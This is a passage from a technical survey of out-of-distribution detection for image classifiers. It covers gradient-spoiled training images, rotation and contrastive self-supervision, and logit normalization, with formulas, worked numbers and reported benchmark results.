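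Much of BootOOD's near-OOD gain depends on the choice of score. Wang and colleagues picked the best of five scores for each dataset. For CIFAR-10 it was the length of the feature vector, which suits the method's design. With plain softmax confidence, BootOOD reached 89.2%, only 1.5 points more than an ordinary network with the same score. On CIFAR-100, feature length gave 43.1%, worse than guessing, and the reported 83.1% comes from the entropy of the prediction. They say they chose the scores using only familiar validation images, but it is unclear how those could show which score best detects unfamiliar ones.

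### Spoiling the training images

Regmi returns to making images, with a method called ASCOOD that needs no generator. It computes how the logit $f_y$ of the correct class changes with each pixel of a training image, and adds a large multiple of this gradient to the image:

$$x'=x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x}$$

The gradient is largest at the pixels that the classifier relies on, usually those of the object. With a large enough $\eta$, the change destroys the object and leaves the background mostly intact, yet it raises the logit of the correct class. The network tends to be confident about the resulting image even though it shows no recognizable object, and training gives the image a uniform target. If $\eta$ is too small, an image of a car, for example, still shows a recognizable car, and the uniform target teaches the network to be less confident on real cars.

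The direction of the change mattered a lot. On new types of car, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 91.9%. Subtracting it, which corrupts the same pixels but lowers the logit, gave 86.3%, and shuffling the important pixels gave 85.4%. On aircraft, the figures were 89.8%, 83.6% and 83.9%. Only the outliers differ, so this is a fairly clean test, and it suggests that outliers the network wrongly accepts work better.

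ASCOOD also standardises the feature vector, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, which fixes its length. This added only one to two points on cars and aircraft. Even without it, ASCOOD scored 90.2% on cars and 88.7% on aircraft, compared with 85.6% and 82.9% for outlier exposure with real images. Spoiled copies of the training images keep the fine detail and backgrounds of the task, which an unrelated collection lacks.

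ASCOOD also beat outlier exposure on data that look nothing like a corrupted photograph. On CIFAR-100, with handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as the unfamiliar inputs, ASCOOD reached an AUROC of 91.4% and outlier exposure 86.8%. The ASCOOD result appears to come from the version that shuffles pixels, and its advantage depended on standardising the features. When Regmi instead divided each feature vector by its length, the AUROC fell to 85.3%, below outlier exposure.

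## Self-supervised objectives: rejecting inputs that fail a task learned without labels

Every form of outlier exposure needs real or synthetic stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. Self-supervised training needs only the familiar images and a pretext task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. A network trained this way on dogs and trucks should predict rotations well for new images of dogs and trucks, but may predict them poorly for objects it has never seen. Its errors can then be evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

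### Predicting a rotation

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added rotation prediction to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their network has a second output head, a layer that receives the same feature vector as the class head but has four outputs, one for each rotation. Training treats each photograph as follows:

1. The network classifies the upright photograph, which gives the usual cross-entropy loss.
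2. The training program makes four copies, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and labels each with its angle.
3. The network processes the copies, and the rotation head predicts the angle of each.
4. The program adds up all the losses and updates both heads and the layers they share.

If $R_r(x)$ is the image turned by angle $r$, and $q_r$ is the probability that the rotation head gives to that angle, the joint loss is

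$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\sum_{r}\log q_r(R_r(x))$$

The class head never has to name a rotated photograph.

A new image goes through the same four rotations. Its rotation error is the average of $-\log q_r(R_r(x))$ over the four copies, which is $\log 4$, or 1.39, for a head that gives every angle the same probability. The detector combines this error with a measure of class confidence, the divergence $H(U;p)-\log k$ familiar from outlier exposure, which grows as the class probabilities become less even:

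$$A(x)=-\frac14\sum_{r}\log q_r(R_r(x))\;-\;\big[H(U;p(x))-\log k\big]$$

A high $A$ means an unfamiliar image. (The formula in the paper adds the two terms, but a familiar image has a low rotation error and a high confidence, so one of them has to be subtracted.)

Suppose that a CIFAR-10 network sees a truck and a dinner plate photographed from above, with these invented probabilities:

| | Truck | Plate |
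|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.91 | 0.955 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Confidence term | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Probability of the correct angle, four copies | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 |
| Rotation error | 0.09 | 1.45 |
| $A(x)$ | −1.76 | −1.02 |

The class head is more confident about the plate, so softmax confidence alone would rank the two images in the wrong order. The rotation error corrects the order here, but it can't always do so because the confidence term has no upper limit. If the class head gave the plate a probability of 0.9991 for one class and 0.0001 for each of the others, the confidence term would be 5.99 and the plate would look much more familiar than the truck.

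### Seventy-two transformations

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) introduced this way of detecting unfamiliar images in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*. They were mainly interested in one-class problems, where there is nothing to classify, so they used transformations as the classes. They combined two options for mirroring, nine for shifting and four for rotating into 72 transformations, and trained a network to tell which one had produced a given image.

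The simplest version of their score applies all 72 transformations to a new image and averages the probabilities the network gives to the correct transformations. A slightly better version also models the usual pattern of outputs on the normal class. Mean AUROC was 86.0% when each CIFAR-10 class in turn was treated as normal, compared with 64.8% for the best of six earlier methods. On larger pictures of cats and dogs, the earlier methods did little better than guessing, while the new method reached 88.8%.

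Golan and El-Yaniv also built a version for labelled data, with one output head for classes and another for transformations. They trained it on CIFAR-10, tested it with Tiny ImageNet and got an AUROC of 95.7%, against 92.1% for ODIN. They used only the transformation head at test time, so the labels could help only through the features the heads shared.

### Results with ten labelled classes

Hendrycks and colleagues compared their combined score with the softmax confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on eight kinds of OOD data. FPR95 is defined here as in the 2018 outlier exposure paper, so it measures how often CIFAR-10 images are wrongly rejected. All figures are percentages.

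| OOD images | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, rotation | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.9 | 98.9 | 25.7 | 2.7 |
| Textures | 87.9 | 97.4 | 45.4 | 8.9 |
| LSUN scenes | 88.5 | 93.2 | 39.5 | 28.7 |
| Places365 scenes | 87.7 | 92.2 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| Mean of all eight | 91.4 | 96.2 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

The ordinary network already did well on the other three test sets, which are random noise and computer-drawn blobs, so they don't inflate the gain. On the five sets of real images alone, mean AUROC rises by nearly six points.

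The improvement is very uneven, though. False rejections almost disappear on textures and house numbers, but fall by only one percentage point on CIFAR-100. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the detector needs a threshold strict enough to reject even some that look very familiar, and the rotation error seems to add almost nothing for those. A pickup truck, for example, has its wheels at the bottom just as CIFAR-10's trucks do. The paper's claim that self-supervision helps with difficult OOD data close to the training set rests mostly on its one-class experiments.

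### One normal class

In the one-class experiments on CIFAR-10, rotation prediction alone had a mean AUROC of 83.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues raised the mean to 90.1% by also shifting each image by zero or eight pixels along each axis and training the network to predict both shifts as well as the rotation. They compared this with outlier exposure, in which a network trained to distinguish the normal class from 80 Million Tiny Images reached 87.3%.

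Neither method was better for every class. With deer as the normal class, the self-supervised network scored 92.7% and outlier exposure 81.7%, but with airplanes they scored 77.5% and 87.6%. Training on both objectives gave 95.6% and beat each method on all ten classes. This required applying the same rotations and shifts to the outliers, because otherwise the network could have recognised outliers by the absence of these transformations.

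The gap was much larger on 30 ImageNet classes, where the self-supervised network scored 85.7% and outlier exposure scored 56.1%. Rotation prediction alone scored 65.3%, which accounts for less than a third of the gap. Adding shift prediction raised the score to 77.9%. Adding self-attention, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image, raised it to 84.8%, and predicting whether the image had been resized brought it to 85.7%. Some of the lead therefore comes from a change in the network rather than the pretext task.

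The 56.1% is also weak evidence of how much outliers can help, because the plain classifier trained with 64 outliers in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* outperformed the self-supervised methods on the same kind of ImageNet test. The 2019 baseline could draw on all of ImageNet-22K, so its poor result probably came from how it was trained.

### Contrastive learning and CSI

Contrastive learning is a pretext task without a fixed list of answers. In SimCLR, the best-known version, the training program makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by cropping, mirroring and changing the colours. The network turns each copy into a feature vector $z$, and the loss rewards it for giving the two copies of one image similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, written $\text{sim}$. For a copy $x$ whose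 partner is $x_+$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z(x),z(x_+))/\tau}}{\sum_{x'\neq x}e^{\text{sim}(z(x),z(x'))/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including the partner, and $\tau$ is a temperature, often 0.5.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), short for "contrasting shifted instances", rotates every photograph by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the results as three further photographs, whose features the network should keep apart from those of the original. If a copy has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 with three unrelated images, its loss is 0.41. Adding a rotated version with a similarity of 0.8 to the batch raises the loss to 0.84, which falls to 0.51 once the network has reduced that similarity to zero. To tell the rotations apart, the network has to represent which way up things are, which plain SimCLR doesn't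 require. CSI also adds a rotation head like the one described above and gives its loss the same weight as the contrastive loss.

The score starts from the features. Tack and colleagues found that two properties of a contrastive network separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and they multiply them:

$$s(x)=\max_m\,\text{sim}(z(x_m),z(x))\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

The first factor is the similarity to the nearest training image $x_m$, and the second is the length of the feature vector. Surprisingly, length matters even though the loss depends only on angles. Tack and colleagues suspect that training can easily bring two copies of a familiar image closer in angle by lengthening their vectors. On one-class CIFAR-10, length alone gave an AUROC of 92.7%, similarity alone 90.1% and the product 93.3%. The full CSI score computes this product for all four rotations of the new image, comparing each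 with training images turned the same way, and adds the rotation head's logits for the correct angles. Averaging over 40 randomly altered copies of the image instead of 4 improved the result by about two points.

With this score, CSI reached 94.3% on one-class CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on the 30 ImageNet classes. To find the source of the gain, Tack and colleagues added one transformation at a time to plain SimCLR, which scored 87.9% on CIFAR-10. They trained the model either to give the transformed image features similar to the original's or, as CSI does, to treat it as a different image. They also measured how well plain SimCLR detected the transformed images as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROC in percent.

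| Transformation | Detectability | As a harmless alteration | As a different image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled pieces | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Missing patch | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Edge filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

Training the network to ignore rotation lowers detection performance by over 11 points, while training it to notice rotation raises performance by more than six. Tack and colleagues conclude that the best transformation is the one that makes images look most unfamiliar while leaving them meaningful. The results for rotation and shuffling fit this conclusion, but the other four transformations each helped by about a point, regardless of how easy they were to detect.

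In this reading, the rotated copies are synthetic outliers, made from the training data like those in the previous section. When Tack and colleagues instead added real outliers, images from outside the training data, as further examples to contrast, detection got worse. They attributed this to the loss also forcing the network to distinguish the outliers from one another.

Both parts of the CSI objective contribute. Contrasting the rotated copies without the rotation head gave 91.6%, and the rotation head without any contrastive loss gave 88.6%. CSI also requires a long training run. *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning* (Moon, Kim and Heo, 2022) reports that labelled CSI processes 280 million images during training on CIFAR-10, compared with 25 million for the rotation method of 2019 and 5 million for an ordinary classifier.

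### Adding labels, and what rotation then contributes

A contrastive network can also serve as a detector without a rotation task. SSD (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) trains a network with SimCLR on unlabelled images and scores a new image by the Mahalanobis distance of its features from those of the training data. When labels are available, supervised contrastive learning pulls together the features of all images of a class, not just two copies of one image. Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a network this way and scored each new image by the distance from its features to a near neighbour among the training features.

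Tack and colleagues extended CSI to labelled data by treating each combination of class and rotation as a separate class, so upright dogs and upside-down dogs have different labels. They then trained an ordinary output layer on the features and used its softmax confidence to detect OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, AUROC was 85.8% with cross-entropy, 88.6% with supervised contrastive learning and 90.5% with CSI. Averaging CSI's predictions over four rotations raised it to 92.2%. Classification accuracy rose from 93.0% with cross-entropy to 94.8% with CSI and 96.1% with averaging.

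Plain rotation prediction adds much less to such a network. Moon and colleagues started from a supervised contrastive network with a mean AUROC of 96.98% over six OOD datasets. Adding a rotation task on separate, rotated copies left it at 96.90%. When both tasks used the same rotated images, AUROC fell to 96.28% and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 94.2%. For an ordinary classifier, the 2019 method had raised the average AUROC over these datasets from 86.1% to 93.7%. Contrastive training may already teach what rotation prediction teaches. The starting AUROC was also unusually high, which left little room for improvement. The same paper's main comparison uses figures from the CSI experiments for supervised contrastive learning, and their average is 92.0%.

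Moon and colleagues think the problem is rotating the whole image. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier keeps only 58% of its accuracy on rotated test photographs, so training it to classify them shifts it away from the images it will be used on. Their task, Localizable Rotation (LoRot), rotates only part of the image. One version rotates a random square, at most half as wide as the image, and the network predicts the angle. The other rotates one of the four quarters, and the network predicts which quarter and which angle, with 16 possible answers. A classifier keeps 90% to 94% of its accuracy on these images, so each one can be used to train both classification and rotation prediction, without extra copies.

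LoRot raised the supervised contrastive network from 96.98% to 97.95%, and accuracy from 95.8% to 96.8%. Added to an ordinary classifier, it raised the average AUROC from 86.1% to about 95%, slightly above the 2019 method. (Two of the six test sets are easy for the wrong reason. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left artefacts in them, so that a simple measure of smoothness could distinguish one from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 95.7%. On their repaired versions LoRot also beat rotation prediction, by one to three points.)

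LoRot's score uses only the class probabilities, not the pretext task, so its gain must come from better features or a less confident class head. The 2019 comparison, by contrast, changed both the training and the score. On house numbers, the two versions of LoRot had AUROCs of 92.6% and 94.4%, below the 96.1% for full rotation. Moon and colleagues suggest this is because rotating a patch of plain background in such a picture changes nothing.

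### Does the task teach shape?

The usual explanation for these gains is that predicting rotation forces a network to learn the shape of objects. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a zebra, which a network can recognize by its stripes alone. To tell whether the zebra is upside down, the network has to find the legs and head. A detector that uses these features should be less likely to mistake striped cloth for a zebra.

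Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network to recognise transformations of the handwritten digit 3, then gradually changed the pixels in a picture of a 0 to raise the network's score. The 0 began to look like a 3. The network had evidently learned something about the form of its normal class, although there is little else to learn from a digit.

This fails when the transformation leaves normal images looking the same, as their other experiments with digits show. With 3 as the normal digit, 8 as the unfamiliar one and mirroring as the only transformation, AUROC was 95.7%. With the roles reversed it was 64.6%, because a mirrored 8 still looks like an 8 and the network had nothing to learn. Replacing mirroring with a shift of seven pixels, with 8 still the normal digit, raised the AUROC to 91.9%.

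Rotation has the same weakness for objects with no upright position. If an object's four rotated copies are identical, the rotation head must give the same four probabilities for each. The probabilities of the correct angles then add up to one, so the average error is at least $\log 4$, however familiar the object is. This didn't matter for the dinner plate, which the detector should reject, but a classifier of plates, cells or satellite pictures would have a high rotation error on its own classes. Tack and colleagues tested such a case, with photographs of textures as the familiar data and textiles as the OOD data. CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, and CSI with added noise did better.

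Individual images of an ordinary class can fail too. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes an upright but very noisy picture of a cat. As the network continued to process it, the probability of "cat" kept rising, but the rotation head predicted 270 degrees. The paper attributes such errors to images with few edges or no clear direction. A detector that adds the rotation error to its score would rate this cat as less familiar than its class probabilities suggest. The problem is probably general, since *Improving Self-Supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier* (Boonlia, Dam and colleagues, 2022) cites a correlation above 0.88 between accuracy at predicting rotations and accuracy at naming familiar classes across altered test sets. Rotation error apparently rises with covariate shift as well as with new classes.

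The opposite failure occurs when an unfamiliar image's rotation is easy to predict. Tack and colleagues trained a rotation network on 30 ImageNet classes without their labels and tested it on Places365 scenes. AUROC was 52.6%, barely better than guessing, compared with 89.9% on textures. Scenes usually have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, and so do many photographs of ships and ambulances. A network can use that cue to predict rotation without learning the shape of a ship. CSI reached 78.3% on the same scenes, so contrasting individual images seems to capture more than orientation.

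Recent work on straightening photographs suggests how general such cues can be. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) trained networks to estimate arbitrary angles, and the best had an average error of 3.76 degrees on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A network that can orient nearly any everyday photograph would have a low rotation error on many unfamiliar ones. The study also had to re-encode its images after rotating them, to remove traces of the rotation that a network could use instead of the content. Quarter turns probably leave fewer traces because they move pixels without blending them, but a pretext task may still have a shortcut.

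Chen, Zhu and Dai (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Self-Supervised Learning in Out-of-Distribution Detection Task*, offer an explanation based on the dimension of the feature space rather than shape. They prove that in networks with a linear last feature layer and the usual penalty on large weights, the features of all possible images end up in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. A rotation head raises that limit by four, from 10 to 14 for CIFAR-10. Familiar images are all upright and share one target for the rotation head, so their features need not spread into the new dimensions, which leaves more room for the features of unfamiliar images.

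More room doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar images will occupy it. Chen and colleagues also use softmax confidence as their score, and any part of a feature vector that is perpendicular to all the class weights has no effect on the logits. A dimension that only the rotation head uses therefore cannot lower the confidence directly. The argument applies better to scores based on distances between features. It also doesn't explain why rotation works so much better on textures than on scenes, which the cues for "up" explain quite easily.

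### Pretext tasks that have nothing to do with the classes

A network that learns only what its pretext task requires may miss the features that distinguish a new class. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) call this label blindness. They consider an image made of two statistically independent parts, where the pretext task depends on one part and the class depends on the other. They prove that a network that keeps only the information the task needs will keep none about the class. No score computed from its features can then distinguish trained classes from new ones. The theorem describes an extreme case, since real tasks and classes are rarely independent and real networks keep more information than they need.

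Their experiments come close to it all the same. They took collections of facial expressions, car models and dishes of food, kept three quarters of the classes for training and used the remaining quarter as OOD data. A face is the right way up whether it is smiling or frowning, so rotation prediction gives a network no reason to learn expressions. These are the AUROCs, in percent, with the better of two feature-based scores for each self-supervised network:

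| Training | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, softmax confidence | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, no labels | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, no labels | 46.6 | 51.1 | 50.7 |

Rotation prediction was no better than guessing on any of the three. The detectors used distances between features rather than the rotation error, and none of the self-supervised networks had a class head, so the results don't apply directly to the joint method of 2019. But they help explain its small gain on CIFAR-100, where many of the new classes also share their upright pose and general build with the old ones.

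SimCLR did reasonably well when Yang and colleagues held out classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the same way, probably because those classes look less alike. The researchers propose adding a small amount of labelled data to self-supervised training so that the features depend at least partly on the classes. The number of labels needed is an open question.

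## Logit normalization: training the direction of the output and not its size

Unlike the methods so far, logit normalization (LogitNorm) changes only the loss on the labelled images. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* to reduce overconfidence, and it greatly improved the detection of several kinds of unfamiliar image. The reason it works is less clear, because after training the size of the logits separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs even though the loss does not depend on that size.

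### Length and direction

The logits of an input form a vector $f = (f_1, \dots, f_k)$ with length $\lVert f\rVert = \sqrt{f_1^2 + \dots + f_k^2}$ and direction $\hat f = f/\lVert f\rVert$. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 changes only the length. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class is the same, but the gap between it and the other logits grows, which increases the softmax confidence.

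Cross-entropy rewards this growth. With the direction held fixed, the loss changes with the length at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lVert f\rVert}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\hat f_i-\hat f_y$$

The sum is a weighted average of the entries of $\hat f$, so it cannot exceed the largest entry. When the correct class $y$ has the largest logit, the rate is therefore negative, and lengthening the logit vector always lowers the loss. The rate can be positive for a misclassified image, but late in training a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so longer logits lower the loss on almost all of them.

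Wei and colleagues tracked the mean length of the logit vector while a network trained on CIFAR-10. It grew both for CIFAR-10 photographs and for images of house numbers, which the network never trained on. In their final comparison, the mean length was 12.80 for CIFAR-10 and 10.91 for house numbers. Logit vectors that long usually give a softmax confidence close to 1, which makes the two sets hard to tell apart by confidence.

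### Dividing by the length

LogitNorm divides the logits by their length, and by a fixed temperature $\tau$, before computing the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{LN}}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{f_i/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}$$

Inside the loss, every logit vector now has length $1/\tau$. Take a classifier with three classes that gives a photograph of class 1 the logits 6, 2 and 0, and then double them:

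| | Logits 6, 2, 0 | Logits 12, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6.32 | 12.65 |
| Direction | 0.949, 0.316, 0 | 0.949, 0.316, 0 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.9796 | 0.9997 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0206 | 0.0003 |
| LogitNorm loss, $\tau = 1$ | 0.652 | 0.652 |

Doubling the logits reduces the cross-entropy by over 98% but doesn't change the LogitNorm loss. The network can lower the LogitNorm loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector, which here means raising the first logit relative to the other two.

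Because the loss stays constant along the line from the origin through $f$, its gradient has no component in that direction. With $q$ for the softmax of the divided logits and $e_y$ for the vector that is 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient is

$$\nabla_f L_{\text{LN}}=\frac{1}{\tau\lVert f\rVert}\,(I-\hat f\hat f^{\top})(q-e_y)$$

The matrix $I-\hat f\hat f^{\top}$ removes the component of $q-e_y$ along $f$. In the example, the gradient is about (−0.021, 0.062, 0.032), which is perpendicular to the logits (6, 2, 0). Doubling the logits halves the gradient because their length is in the denominator.

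A step perpendicular to a vector makes it slightly longer, because the new vector is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are the old vector and the step. If a gradient step with a learning rate of one were applied directly to the logits, they would become about 6.021, 1.938 and −0.032, and their length would rise from 6.3246 to 6.3250. LogitNorm therefore doesn't hold the length constant outside the loss, although increasing the length no longer lowers the loss.

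Logit normalization divides the logits by their length only during training. At test time, the classifier and the detector use the original logits, since dividing them would discard their length. The detector usually scores inputs by their ordinary softmax confidence.

### The temperature and the smallest possible loss

Fixing the length limits how low the loss can go. Each divided logit lies between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$. The loss would be smallest if the correct class had $1/\tau$ and all the others had $-1/\tau$. The correct class would then lead by $2/\tau$, so each of the other $k-1$ classes would have $e^{-2/\tau}$ times the correct class's probability. Since the probabilities add up to one, the correct class would get one part in $1+(k-1)e^{-2/\tau}$. The negative logarithm of that share is the lower bound that Wei and colleagues derived:

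$$L_{\text{LN}}\ge\log\!\big(1+(k-1)e^{-2/\tau}\big)$$

With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the bound is 0.797. No network can reach it, because a vector with those entries would be longer than $1/\tau$. The correct class can lead all the others at once by at most $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}/\tau$, so the true minimum is about 1.42. Even at that minimum, the correct class gets only 24% of the probability inside the loss.

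A small temperature removes the problem. Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.05, using Gaussian noise as a stand-in for unfamiliar data, and chose 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The divided logits then have length 25, about twice the average under cross-entropy, and the LogitNorm loss of the example falls to about one ten-millionth. Predictions inside the loss can therefore be almost certain, so LogitNorm, unlike outlier exposure, does not train a network to give uncertain predictions. Its predictions are less confident in use because they are computed from the undivided logits, which are much shorter than 25.

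### Why the length still separates inputs

After training with LogitNorm, the mean length of the logit vector was 1.48 for the familiar CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.49 for the unfamiliar house numbers, a ratio of about 3. Under cross-entropy, the ratio was 1.17.

With ten classes, a logit vector of length 0.49 cannot give a softmax confidence above 16%, whatever its direction, while one of length 1.48 can reach 35%. The softmax is far from saturated at these lengths, so a difference in length affects the score. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with one familiar image and one unfamiliar image. The network trained with cross-entropy gave both a confidence of 1.0, while the one trained with LogitNorm gave the familiar image 0.66 and the unfamiliar one 0.14.

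The unfamiliar images had shorter logits when measured, but the reason is still a conjecture. Wei and colleagues prove only that cross-entropy favours long logits, and they leave a theory of why their loss improves detection to future work. The small overall size of the logits is easier to explain. Training includes weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and a loss that ignores length probably does little to counteract it.

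The perpendicular gradient may explain the gap. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studies networks such as SimCLR, whose loss depends only on the angles between feature vectors. The paper proves that a gradient step on such a loss never shortens a feature vector when applied directly to that vector. Features that occur often in the training data receive many steps, so their vectors should grow longest. In a simulation with four classes of unequal size, the more common classes did end up with longer vectors.

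The same pattern appeared with real images. Draganov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 without labels and found that feature vectors were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. The pattern also held when they swapped the two datasets. This may be why feature length worked so well as part of the CSI score, although CSI's contrastive loss also does not depend on length.

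LogitNorm's gradient is also perpendicular to the logit vector, and its size is also inversely proportional to the vector's length. Applying the same explanation to LogitNorm is still a guess, because training adjusts weights, not the logits of individual images. A change that lengthens the logit vectors of trucks could also lengthen that of an unfamiliar van. Draganov and colleagues leave open how a vector's length relates mathematically to an input's distance from the training data.

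LogitNorm may also just strengthen a tendency that exists without it. Dhamija and colleagues noticed in 2018 that unfamiliar inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors, and the lengths under cross-entropy already show this difference, at 12.80 for familiar inputs and 10.91 for unfamiliar ones.

### The results of 2022

Wei and colleagues trained wide residual networks five times with each loss and used softmax confidence as the score for both. The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones.

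| OOD images | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.1 | 28.6 | 84.1 | 70.7 |
| House numbers | 50.3 | 8.0 | 79.1 | 46.0 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 33.3 | 2.4 | 67.9 | 13.9 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 42.5 | 10.9 | 82.2 | 68.7 |
| iSUN scenes | 46.6 | 12.3 | 84.5 | 71.5 |
| Places365 scenes | 60.2 | 31.6 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
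| Mean | 49.5 | 15.7 | 79.8 | 58.5 |

Mean AUROC rose from 91.6% to 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1% to 85.7% on CIFAR-100. Two other network designs gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Classification accuracy hardly changed, going from 94.75% to 94.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.23% to 75.12% on CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-100 gains vary widely between test sets. The loss made almost no difference on Places365, while the cropped LSUN scenes account for a large part of the average improvement. With those scenes excluded, the loss lowers the mean from 82.2% to 67.4%, an improvement of 15 points instead of 21. None of the six test sets is near-OOD for these classifiers, so the experiments provide little evidence about unfamiliar objects that resemble the trained ones.

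Part of the CIFAR-10 gain was also available without retraining, since replacing softmax confidence with energy on the ordinary network lowered its mean FPR95 from 49.5% to 26.8%. LogitNorm still did better, reaching 19.1% with energy and 13.0% with ODIN. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network did best with ODIN, at 70.7%, and LogitNorm lowered this to 58.1%. Places365 was again the exception, as LogitNorm raised its FPR95 by about one point with either score.

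### Penalising the length instead

If long logits are the problem, an obvious alternative is to keep cross-entropy and add a penalty on them:

$$L=-\log p_y+\lambda\lVert f\rVert$$

Wei and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 0.05$. It made the logits short, as intended, but detection was worse than with plain cross-entropy. Mean FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 57.6%, and AUROC fell from 91.6% to 73.3%.

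The penalty worked poorly because it shrank the logits for both datasets to nearly the same mean length, 1.90 for CIFAR-10 and 1.74 for house numbers. Short logits are evidently not enough for good detection, which needs a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Wei and colleagues also found that training sometimes failed to converge when they set $\lambda$ too high. They report detection results for only one strength of the penalty, but LogitNorm did much better.

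### Confidence far below accuracy

The short logits make the network's raw probabilities badly calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between accuracy and confidence, over groups of predictions with similar confidence. It was 67% for the CIFAR-10 network trained with LogitNorm, compared with 3.2% under cross-entropy. With an accuracy near 95%, a gap of 67 points implies an average confidence of roughly 28%.

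Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out familiar images. Here the constant must be well below 1 so that the logits grow. The error then fell to 0.41%, slightly lower than the 0.66% for the ordinary network after the same scaling. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 70.5% to 1.67%, compared with 2.18% for the ordinary network.

These figures describe only familiar images. Enlarging the logits also raises the confidence for unfamiliar images, so anyone who applies temperature scaling has to choose the detection threshold again. Before scaling, a rule such as "reject anything below 50%" would reject most of the familiar photographs.

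### Cosine losses and Generalized ODIN

Two earlier methods also divide the logits during training, but they use different divisors. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, start from the feature vector $z$ and the weight vector $w_i$ that the output layer holds for each class. They replace the usual logit with the cosine of the angle between the two, multiplied by a scale $s$:

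$$f_i=s(z)\,\cos\theta_i,\qquad \cos\theta_i=\frac{w_i^{\top}z}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

The network predicts the scale $s$ separately for each image. The detector uses only the largest cosine as its score, so an image counts as familiar if its features point in nearly the same direction as some class's weights. Length does not affect the score, whereas under LogitNorm it seems to carry much of the information.

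On CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network, the cosine method raised AUROC from 79.8% to 97.5% for house numbers and from 89.3% to 92.5% for photographs of food. Classification accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.5%. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a second, ordinary network for classification if the drop matters.

The results depended heavily on the scale. When they fixed it by hand and tested with Tiny ImageNet, a CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 96.5% at a scale of 32 but only 62.0% at 128. A CIFAR-100 network did best at 64, with 95.7%. When they let the network predict the scale and exempted the output layer from weight decay, AUROC was 97.7% for CIFAR-10 and 95.8% for CIFAR-100. Predicting the scale helped even with ordinary logits, raising AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.2% to 95.7%. They say it is an open question why the method works.

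They also noticed that widely shared cropped copies of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet have a black frame two pixels wide, which makes the pictures easier to recognise as unfamiliar. If the cropped LSUN scenes in the LogitNorm experiments came from the same source, the frame may have helped there too. It probably isn't the main cause, since removing it lowered the cosine method's AUROC on CIFAR-100 only from 96.1% to 94.9%.

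Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, arrived at a similar design from probability theory. A classifier's output is the probability of a class given that the input is familiar, which equals a ratio:

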